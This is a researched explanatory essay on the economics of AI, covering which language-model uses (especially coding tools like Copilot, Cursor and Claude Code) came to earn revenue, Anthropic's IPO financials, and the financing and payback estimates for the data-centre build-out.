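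Amazon lost OpenAI as a customer in 2016 after a disagreement over terms and marketing. In November 2025, Amazon signed a seven-year contract to supply OpenAI with $38 billion of computing. Amazon had missed the chance to buy a large stake for $1 billion in 2019, but it could still sell computing to OpenAI once demand was obvious.

Other laboratories with similar ambitions did much worse. Vicarious, an American company that hoped to build human-like intelligence, started in 2010, the same year as DeepMind. Founders Fund and Musk backed both companies. Vicarious raised about $250 million and later turned to robotics. In 2022 a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought it for about $100 million. Element AI, founded in Montreal in 2016, raised about $257 million to bring AI research to businesses. It was sold in 2020 for a reported $230 million.

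In 2010 the case for investing in Vicarious was much the same as for DeepMind, since both had able founders and a long-term research agenda. Founders Fund invested in both, so it did not have to know which would succeed.

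## Which uses of language models came to pay

By late 2026, companies spent more on language models for programming than for any other use, although only a small share of ChatGPT messages were about code. Tools for writing marketing text had earned money earlier, but their customers could soon get similar text from ChatGPT for free. Forecasters named most of these uses in advance but were much worse at predicting which ones would earn the most.

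### Forecasts from 2020 to 2023

In May 2020, before GPT-3 had any customers, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They expected language models to help complete code and prose, correct grammar, write stories for games, improve search results and answer questions. People now use language models for all of these. The paper listed code first but didn't rank the uses by value.

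In March 2021 OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and it described three of them. Viable summarised customer feedback, Fable Studio created characters for interactive stories, and Algolia improved website search. None of the three was for programmers. Murati's later remark that OpenAI had no idea programming would be so popular therefore seems fair, although OpenAI had already thought of that use.

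In September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI*, an essay with a chart predicting what models would be able to do and when. They put question marks after the future dates and called everything from 2025 onwards a guess.

| Kind of work | Sequoia's guess for 2025 | Sequoia's guess for 2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Final drafts better than the average person's | Final drafts better than professional writers' | First guess about right for routine documents |
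| Code | A draft product from a written description | A finished product, better than full-time developers' | First guess right, second partly achieved early |
| Images | Final drafts in product design and architecture | Better than professional artists and designers | First guess too early for many design projects |
| Video, 3D and games | Second drafts | Personalised games and films | First guess about right for short video clips |

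The scores are rough, because Sequoia didn't define a "final draft" or explain how to compare one with a professional's. The evidence is clearest for code. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). These agents are language models that carry out a task in many steps, using other software as they go. So some companies already rely on software that AI helped them build.

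The chart gave all four kinds of work equal space and included no forecast of what customers would pay for each. But Huang and Grady wrote that code generation was likely to have a large effect on programmers' productivity in the near term.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) estimated that about three quarters of the value from using the technology would come from customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. It estimated that AI could save 30 to 45 per cent of the cost of customer service and 20 to 45 per cent of spending on software engineering. But in 2025 companies spent $4 billion on AI for coding, $660 million on AI for marketing and $630 million on AI for looking after existing customers, according to SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc.?*, which takes its figures from the venture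 firm Menlo Ventures. This doesn't disprove McKinsey's estimates, because a tool can be worth much more than it costs. But someone who divided an investment equally among McKinsey's four areas would have put most of it into slower markets.

### Marketing text

Jasper, an American company founded in early 2021, sold software that wrote advertisements, blog posts and product descriptions. A customer chose a template, such as one for a Facebook advertisement, and typed a few facts about the product. Jasper turned these into a request for GPT-3 and displayed the answer. Marketing departments were good early customers because they needed a lot of short text, and an editor could quickly fix a weak sentence.

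Jasper reportedly expected about $75 million in revenue in 2022. That October it raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free and could write the same kinds of text without a template. In 2023 Jasper laid off staff, reportedly cut the internal value of its shares by 20 per cent, and replaced its chief executive. It survived by concentrating on large marketing departments, which wanted tools for managing whole campaigns and keeping to a company's style.

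Jasper's backers had identified a use that customers would pay for, but they wrongly expected Jasper to keep those customers. Jasper lost its advantage when OpenAI, its own supplier, began to serve the public directly, whereas VisiCalc had lost its users to a rival spreadsheet. Each improvement in OpenAI's models made Jasper's product better but also reduced the need for its templates.

### ChatGPT

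OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", to learn its strengths and weaknesses from users. The underlying model was only modestly better than one developers could already use, but OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, so people no longer had to phrase a task as the beginning of a text. A million people signed up in five days. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023, and by October 2025 more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

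Investors paid far more once they had seen this demand. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to a headline in *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026), from the Chinese news site DoNews. The earlier figure of more than $20 billion is a run rate, which scales up revenue from the latest month or quarter to a full year.

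OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion for the year, including what it earned from businesses, comes to about $16 for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT earned so much because it had so many users, though most of them paid nothing.

### From Copilot to Claude Code

Programmers could buy a language-model product before ChatGPT existed. GitHub, a Microsoft company where many programmers store their code, offered a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and began charging $10 a month a year later. Copilot worked inside the code editor and suggested the next few lines, which the programmer could accept with one key or ignore.

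Nat Friedman, who then ran GitHub, later recalled that his team had first considered a chatbot for programming questions, but it was wrong too often. A wrong suggestion from Copilot wasted only a second or two of the user's time. Copilot had 1.3 million paying subscribers by January 2024 and 4.7 million two years later. But The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2023 Microsoft was losing an average of more than $20 a month on each user.

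The founders of Cursor, Copilot's best-known challenger, also started outside programming, working on AI for mechanical engineers before they decided to build a code editor. Cursor could read a whole project and change several files at once. Its company, Anysphere, raised $8 million in a 2023 round led by OpenAI's start-up fund. By November 2025 it had annualized revenue of more than $1 billion and a valuation of $29.3 billion. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and, as DevOps.com reported in December 2026, renamed it Grok Build.

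Claude Code began as an Anthropic engineer's internal prototype, and colleagues adopted it before Anthropic offered it to customers in February 2025. A user describes a change in ordinary language, and Claude Code finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment site inter.capital. PitchBook (2026) also gives the $2.5 billion figure.

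The best available estimate of the whole market is from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on company spending that combines a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers with Menlo's own analysis. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in flattering results. 岳 (2026) explains in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that Menlo's figures are run rates as of September 2026. Actual spending for the year will be lower because the market is growing so fast.

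| Applications bought by companies | Run rate, September 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 7.7-fold |
| Chatbots and office assistants | $25.0 billion | 3-fold |
| Everything else | about $18 billion | – |

Coding made up 44 per cent of what companies spent on AI applications. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together took $24.0 billion of it, up from about $1 billion a year earlier, while independent companies such as Cursor took $10.1 billion, according to Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. The independents' sales had grown 2.9-fold, so they must have been about $3.5 billion a year earlier, or more than three quarters of the market. Their share then fell to 30 per cent. Like Jasper, they were buying models from companies that had started to compete with them, but spending on coding was growing fast enough that their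 sales still rose.

### Why programming paid early

A programmer can often test whether an answer is right. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. The user first asks an AI model and checks its answer, then does the whole task by hand if the answer is wrong. If the model is right with probability p and checking takes c minutes, the average time saved is 60p − c minutes.

| Chance that the model is right | Checking takes 5 minutes | Checking takes 40 minutes |
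|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31 minutes saved | 4 minutes lost |
| 90% | 49 minutes saved | 14 minutes saved |

A programmer with good automatic tests may be able to check a language model's answer in five minutes, while a lawyer who has to confirm every citation in a memo may need forty. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time is therefore useful to the programmer but a nuisance to the lawyer, who has to wait for a better one.

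Tests also let a computer choose among many attempts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of OpenAI's Codex model 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8 per cent of them with one attempt each, and 70.2 per cent when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to pass the tests. AI companies can also train a model by having it write programs and rewarding the ones that pass. This takes much less human judgement than grading essays.

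Programmers are also expensive. Their median pay in the United States was about $133,000 in 2024, or $64 an hour. Claude Code costs companies an average of $150 to $250 a month for each developer, according to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, so it covers its price if it saves each of them only about two and a half to four hours a month. Programmers' work was also already digital, so a model could read the code, change it and run it without new equipment, and a programmer could undo a bad change.

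Lorica (2026) adds in *Anthropic's IPO* that companies may respond to cheaper software by building more of it. But an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. If that is right, early sales to programmers are a poor guide to how much other office workers will buy.

A program can pass its tests and still be badly designed, and programmers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers who used Copilot finished a small web server 56 per cent faster than those who didn't. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. They used tools from early 2025, before coding agents improved greatly. Both studies measured time on particular tasks, so neither shows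 how much companies gained. Later spending shows that many companies thought the tools were worth buying.

### Who foresaw it

Several people saw early that AI would help write code. The start-up Kite began working on this in 2014 and attracted 500,000 monthly users. It closed in 2022, when GitHub was already charging for Copilot. Kite's founder, Adam Smith, said the technology had not been good enough and its users would not pay. Like the fibre companies that were right about data traffic, Kite was right about the use but did not last long enough to benefit.

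GitHub has the best claim to have foreseen that people would pay for help with coding, since it priced and launched Copilot before ChatGPT came out. But Copilot's early suggestions of a few lines were very different from an agent that works alone for an hour, and few people in 2021 publicly forecast that coding agents would be earning tens of billions of dollars within five years. Investors valued a marketing-text company at $1.5 billion in late 2022, while Cursor's founders raised only $8 million a year later. Anyone who had invested in both would have done very well without knowing in advance which use would be larger.

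### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, gave the first detailed look at the finances of a company that earns much of its money from programming. The annual figures and those for the first two quarters of 2026 come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The third-quarter figures come from an updated filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

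| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic therefore earned more in the first three months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Documents that Bloomberg saw in August gave matching figures for the first two quarters, according to Fortune (2026). Between the second quarter and the third, growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals.

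Claude Code was one of the main contributors to this growth, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic credits it with changing the market's understanding of what AI could do. In January 2026 Anthropic also released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work such as reading files and filling in spreadsheets. Anthropic told investors that people were adopting Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). But users of Anthropic's main business plan who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, much less than programmers do.

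A small number of customers provide much of Anthropic's revenue. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that about 250 customers pay the company at least $10 million a year, and that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those five paid about $8 billion. Half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, but these payments make up less than 0.1 per cent of their expenses. They could spend far more if they found enough work for its models.

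Existing customers have increased their spending quickly. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of 900 per cent, which means that the customers it had in the earlier period were together paying nine times as much, even after counting those who had left. Lorica points out that many had started with very small amounts, so this rate can't last.

Customers could also cut back quickly. Sales charged by usage made up 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, while its computing contracts commit it for years. Lower prices and discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. After a cut of that size, a customer has to run two thirds more tasks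 to spend the same amount.

Rojas argues that companies rarely change coding tools once they have built their procedures around one. Lorica notes that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than about six months old. Both can be true if customers keep the tool and change the model inside it. In that case, their loyalty to the tool would depend on Anthropic continuing to release competitive models.

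### Frequent use and paid use

The most common uses of ChatGPT look very different from the uses that bring in the most revenue. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, without any researcher reading them. By June 2025, 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, such as tutoring or exercise plans, made up 29 per cent of messages. Writing and looking up information each made up 24 per cent, and programming only 4.2 per cent.

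The study covered only personal accounts, so it left out business subscriptions and software that uses OpenAI's models directly, where much of the programming happens. And 4.2 per cent of 18 billion messages a week is still about 750 million.

Anthropic's customers are more technical. The January 2026 edition of its *Economic Index* covers a million conversations with its Claude chatbot and a million exchanges with customers' software from November 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up about a third of the conversations and nearly half of the software traffic. DoNews reports that a later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Those users averaged 20 hours a week with Claude Code. They made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, and Claude carried out about 80 per cent of the work.

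People send ChatGPT many questions that they could have typed into a search engine for free. The answers may be very useful, but few people would pay much for each one. When a language model saves a programmer time, the programmer's employer benefits and usually pays for the model. A coding agent also uses much more computing than a short answer, because it reads many files and makes many attempts, so a company that charges by usage earns more from each request.

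| Group | Monthly spending on AI |
|---|---|
| Americans who pay for AI themselves | $25 (median) |
| Claude business users who don't write code | under $75 (average) |
| Company developers using Claude Code | $150–250 (average) |
| The top 1 per cent of Americans who pay | $903 (average) |

The figures for individuals come from ClawBeat's *Only 4.5% of Americans Pay for AI* (2026), an automated summary of Andreessen Horowitz data, so they are less reliable than the rest. If they are right, more than 95 per cent of Americans don't pay for AI themselves. Someone ranking uses by popularity in 2023 would probably have put programming well down the list. Counting users can still make sense for a company that plans to sell advertising, since it can earn money from people who won't pay.

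### The claim that 95 per cent of companies got no return

In July 2025 NANDA, a group at MIT, published *The GenAI Divide*, which stated that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The claim rattled markets that summer, according to Menlo Ventures' report *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). NANDA had reviewed more than 300 publicly known AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences. It counted a project as successful if it went beyond a pilot and had a measurable effect about six months later.

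| Share of all organisations | Considered it | Ran a pilot | Put it into use successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95 per cent covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell, including those that never tried a task-specific tool. Twenty per cent of organisations piloted such a tool and 5 per cent succeeded, so a quarter of the pilots succeeded. For general chatbots, 50 per cent ran a pilot and 40 per cent succeeded, a success rate of 80 per cent, although NANDA thought chatbots mostly helped individual workers and did little for company profits. The sample was small. If the percentages come from the 52 organisations interviewed, 5 per cent is fewer than three of them.

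Critics such as the Marketing AI Institute objected to the NANDA report's small sample and narrow definition of success. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and its report recommended such systems. Even so, the low success rate for specialised tools fits the history of electricity, since a company often has to change its procedures before such a tool helps.

One successful pilot can pay for many failed ones, as in venture investing, so a high failure rate doesn't prove the pilots were a waste of money. If 20 pilots cost $100,000 each and the only successful one saves $3 million, the company gains $1 million overall.

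Later surveys had mixed results. In late 2025 the Wharton School reported that about three quarters of the American business leaders it surveyed saw a positive return on generative AI. But in a PwC survey published in January 2026, 56 per cent of chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and only 12 per cent had seen both. Wharton asked leaders to judge their returns overall, while PwC asked specifically about changes in revenue and costs.

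Most companies still don't measure returns carefully. Only 10 per cent of organisations had a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure that their finance department had reviewed, according to VentureBeat's September 2026 survey, the *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*. The other 90 per cent may have gained or lost money without knowing how much, so the figure doesn't show that they saw no return.

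Companies nevertheless plan to spend more. Madrona, a venture firm that invests in AI, found in its *Enterprise AI Report* (2026) that 74 per cent intended to raise their AI budgets within a year and almost none were cutting them. Crawford Del Prete, a former president of the research firm IDC, said in October 2026 that he saw early signs of higher productivity but that "we're not yet seeing them in the numbers" (Vellante (2026), in *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*). Rising budgets show that managers expect a return, but some will not get one.

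### Uses that may come next

The work that AI can do is also changing quickly. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The freelancers who first did the projects earned about $630 and took about 29 hours per project on average. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, and many agents delivered incomplete work or damaged files.

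In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent. On 240 projects, that would be a rise from 6 successes to about 99 in 13 months. Much of the improvement was very recent, since Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

The index doesn't measure demand, and it leaves out work that requires talking to the client. A customer also still has to find out which 41 per cent of the agent's projects succeeded. Checking a building design may take an expert hours, which is one reason such work may earn money later than programming did. But an investor who judged in October 2025 that AI could not do professional design would have had to reconsider within about a year.

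## The data-centre build-out since 2023

Since 2023, a few American technology companies have spent more than $1 trillion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They paid for nearly all of it out of profits until late 2025, and have borrowed much more since. AI revenue is growing quickly, but the chips may be worth little after about five years, so revenue has to grow much more in a short time.

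### What the companies are spending

Most of the spending comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centres. The combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The paper projects more than $800 billion for 2026.

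Forecasters have kept raising their investment forecasts. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) reported in May that Goldman Sachs forecast $700 billion for the year. By September the bank expected about $800 billion, and analysts on average expected $1.1 trillion for 2027, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026).

The table gives Goldman's forecasts of what six companies will spend on AI computing in 2026 and 2027 together, as reported by 赵 in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. The same companies spent about $633 billion from 2023 to 2025.

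| Company | Forecast for 2026 and 2027 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | $470 billion |
| Amazon | $424 billion |
| Microsoft | $327 billion |
| Meta | $309 billion |
| Oracle | $165 billion |
| SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI | $31 billion |
| Total | about $1.73 trillion |

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use, costs $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion and the power supply for $0.4 billion. The other $5.6 billion goes on chips and other computing equipment, which will be out of date long before the building is.

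### From profits to borrowed money

Until recently the large AI companies paid for their data centres almost entirely from retained earnings, so credit conditions hardly affected them. That changed in late 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five largest spenders' capital expenditure in 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. *The economics of the AI boom*, an analysis on a personal website, puts the share they pay from their own cash at about 60 per cent, down from about 100 per cent three years earlier.

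Morgan Stanley estimated that the world would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028, and that the hyperscalers' own cash would cover $1.4 trillion. It expected private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks) to supply about $800 billion of the rest, corporate bonds about $200 billion, and securities backed by loans or rents about $150 billion. Goldman's spending forecasts have since far exceeded $2.9 trillion.

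Much of the new debt does not appear in the hyperscalers' own accounts. The best-known case is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which Van Nieuwerburgh describes in a March 2026 draft of the same paper. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to the private-credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90 per cent of the project's value. Meta will rent the campus from 2029 under five successive four-year leases. It can leave at each renewal, but the owners would then sell the campus. If it sold for less than a guaranteed price, Meta would have to pay the difference, which could be very large.

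The joint venture pays 6.58 per cent on its debt, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Over the life of the loan, this adds more than $5 billion in interest, which Meta will pay through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because shareholders value it as a software company and might value it less if it owned so much debt-funded property. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets.

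A hyperscaler that moves debt to a joint venture usually still takes on the risk of delays and cost overruns, according to the law firm White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. Some lenders take more risk by accepting the chips as collateral, Chicago Booth reports.

Suppliers have also become a source of money for AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised large sums from Nvidia and some of the hyperscalers, according to *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, by the Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026). Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on that company's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the arrangement has paid for anything yet. The chipmaker's investment and its future sales to the laboratory then both depend on whether the laboratory finds enough customers.

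### The revenue gap from 2023 to 2025

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, estimated in September 2023 how much revenue the new chips would have to bring in. Nvidia was selling them at a rate of about $50 billion a year. Cahn doubled that to include electricity, buildings and the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the computers could keep half their revenue as gross profit. This gave $200 billion, to be earned over the life of one year's chips. He thought AI revenue would fall about $125 billion short.

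By mid-2024 Nvidia's annual rate of sales was heading for $150 billion, and the same calculation gave $600 billion, with a gap of about $500 billion. Axios' *AI's problem* (2024) quotes Cahn warning against the "delusion" that artificial general intelligence was about to arrive and would make everybody rich quickly. Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, said that building things the world had no use for, or was not ready for, "typically ends badly".

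Cahn's method is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how long investors have to wait for returns. It also assumes that a company using the chips needs a 50 per cent margin, whatever it does with them. Cahn did not say that AI was useless. Revenue has grown rapidly since he wrote, but that doesn't show he was wrong, because spending has grown rapidly too.

In September 2025 the consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power required to meet expected demand, and that it would fall $800 billion short, according to Fortune (2025). A few weeks later, Joseph Briggs and colleagues at Goldman argued that total spending was not too high. As Fortune reported, they put AI investment at less than 1 per cent of American GDP, compared with 2 to 5 per cent in earlier technology booms. They also estimated that the income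 AI would produce for owners of capital in the United States had a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion.

The comparison with earlier booms went out of date within a year. Van Nieuwerburgh projects spending that averages 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. His March draft gives 2.4 per cent for the railways, 1.1 per cent for electrification and 0.8 per cent for the telecoms boom. The $8 trillion estimate may still be right, but it covers the whole economy. The telecoms crash showed that customers can gain a great deal from infrastructure even when its owners lose money.

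### Why late revenue costs so much

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years, and its investors require 10 per cent a year. To recover the money with that return in equal yearly amounts, it needs

100 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $26.4 billion a year.

If running costs take 40 per cent of revenue, the company needs $44 billion in revenue each year. If customers arrive two years late, it needs $81 billion in each of the remaining three years, because the chips still wear out or become outdated after five years and the unpaid return accumulates during the delay. The true figure would be higher, since this calculation ignores running costs in the two idle years.

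| Useful life of a $100 billion asset | Yearly revenue needed if sales start at once | Yearly revenue needed if sales start two years late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $67 billion | $222 billion, all in the third year |
| 5 years | $44 billion | $81 billion |
| 6 years | $38 billion | $64 billion |
| 15 years | $22 billion | $28 billion |

A two-year delay in sales raises the yearly revenue needed by 84 per cent for a five-year asset, but by only 30 per cent for a fifteen-year one. Someone who builds a power line before its customers arrive can therefore misjudge the date and still do fairly well, while a chip owner has little room for error. The delay also matters more than the return investors require. Raising that return from 10 to 15 per cent, with sales starting on time, would increase the yearly revenue needed for the five-year asset from $44 billion to about $50 billion.

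### Three estimates from September 2026

Within about a week in September 2026, the Stanford economists published a new estimate of the gap, Goldman published its own payback calculations, and Van Nieuwerburgh presented his paper at the Brookings Institution. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) introduces all three. The three analyses measure different things, so their headline figures are hard to compare directly.

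Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, estimate that the six companies in Goldman's table have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it, a gap of about $920 billion. They then calculate how much future revenue, discounted for the time investors wait, would pay for that spending. The companies would need $2.4 trillion over the next six years to earn just what their lenders and shareholders require, or $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses. In the next year they would need $520 billion to $850 billion, roughly three to four and a half times this year's AI revenue.

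The main assumption is that chips bring in revenue for five or six years and are worth nothing afterwards. Peck adds that the calculation assumes no large rise in the cost of capital, although interest rates were already rising. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that if the companies spend the $5.7 trillion they plan to from 2026 to 2030, the companies will need $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion in revenue over ten years. The lower figure is about as much as these companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

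The $920 billion gap is weaker evidence of a bubble than it looks, because fast growth in spending produces a large gap even when every investment is sound. Suppose a company spends 100 on chips in one year, 200 in the next and 400 in the third. Each batch takes a year to install and then earns exactly enough over five years to give investors their 10 per cent return, with the same running costs as before. After three years the company has spent 700 and received about 194 in revenue, or 28 per cent of its spending. The real companies have received about 23 per cent, which is lower but not wildly different. The revenue they will need in future is a better test for a bubble than the gap so far.

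Goldman's most detailed calculation, by a team under Eric Sheridan, covers only the $1.73 trillion that the six companies are expected to spend in 2026 and 2027. It asks what revenue they would need from 2028 to 2030 to earn a 15 per cent return after tax. Goldman assumes that computing equipment, about 70 per cent of the spending, lasts five years, while land and buildings last fifteen. The yearly cost then has three parts:

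- $276 billion for the wear and ageing of the assets
- about $34 billion to run them
- about $164 billion of profit before tax.

Together these come to about $474 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion over the three years. The profit target is 15 per cent of roughly $863 billion, half of the money spent. Using half is reasonable if it represents the average value of the assets as they wear out. An investor wanting 15 per cent a year on the full $1.73 trillion would need revenue of about $640 billion a year.

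Just to cover their costs, the companies would still need about $920 billion in revenue over three years, close to the $300 billion a year that another Goldman analyst, Ryan Hammond, gives as the break-even point. Bernstein and Cummings define "break even" more strictly, to include the return that investors require. Peck reports that the companies' AI revenue was still below even Goldman's break-even level, though the bank was more hopeful that they would eventually earn a return.

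Van Nieuwerburgh estimates only the cost of the American build-out, which he puts at $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032. He expects builders to finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 at about $41 billion per gigawatt, or about $7.5 trillion. The rest is early spending on another 118 gigawatts due after 2032. The estimate depends on how many planned projects are built. His March draft put the total at $8.2 trillion. In October, EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion* (2026) reported on a Columbia Business School model that allows for cancelled and smaller projects. The model estimates that investment will be nearly $9 trillion and that the revenue eventually needed will be $3.55 trillion a year.

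Several analysts have reached similar answers. In their October article, Bernstein and Cummings cite a comparison by Callum Williams of The Economist, in which estimates of the additional AI revenue needed by 2030 range from $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year, about five or six times the current level. This agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are right, since anyone who assumes similar spending plans and chip lives will get a similar answer. The companies could also spend less after 2027, and would then need less revenue to justify their spending.

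### How long a chip stays useful

Technology companies generally expect AI chips to earn money for five or six years. Sceptics think three years is more realistic and point out that Nvidia releases a new generation every year. Goldman calculates that a three-year life would raise annual depreciation by about $160 billion and the revenue needed by about a third.

In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. A longer estimate raises reported profits because the company spreads the cost over more years. Chips that cost $100 billion reduce profit by $20 billion a year over five years, or by $33 billion a year over three. The company has spent the same cash either way, so changing the estimate doesn't make the investment any better or worse.

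A chip can still work and no longer be worth using. Suppose a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity. For each megawatt, its old chips earn $10 million a year and cost $4 million to run, leaving $6 million. New chips would earn $25 million, cost $4 million to run and need another $12 million a year to cover their purchase, leaving $9 million. The owner should replace the old chips, even though they are still profitable. If the owner can get more electricity, it makes sense to buy the new chips and keep the old ones running too.

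A shortage of chips keeps old ones in use, while a shortage of electricity encourages owners to throw them out. So far there has been plenty of work for old chips, and owners can move them from training new models to simpler jobs, such as answering routine questions. Few of the chips bought during the current boom are five years old, so nobody has much direct evidence of what they will earn at that age.

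### Who bears the uncertainty

Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), an analysis of its prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts up to $750 billion, of which at least $475 billion is for cloud services and most of the rest is for leasing chips. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the computers.

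Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, the work that customers had contracted for but not yet received was worth about $10.8 billion, little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic has started offering lower prices to companies that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years.

If the $800 billion fell due evenly over eight years, Anthropic would owe $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, and it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At recent growth rates it could easily cover the payments, but if revenue stopped growing, it would run out of money within a few years.

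Growth has so far reduced Anthropic's computing costs relative to its revenue. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Bernstein and Cummings had cited the large losses of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 as evidence of a bubble. For Anthropic at least, those figures were soon out of date, although the company made an operating loss again in the third quarter of 2026.

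By mid-2026, customers had ordered about $1.69 trillion of future services, mostly cloud computing, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Goldman considers these orders the best evidence that the hyperscalers will earn enough, since the three companies would need only about 59 per cent of that amount to reach their share of the revenue target. But a considerable part of the orders comes from a few AI laboratories that depend on continued funding from investors. If they can't pay, their suppliers would lose revenue too.

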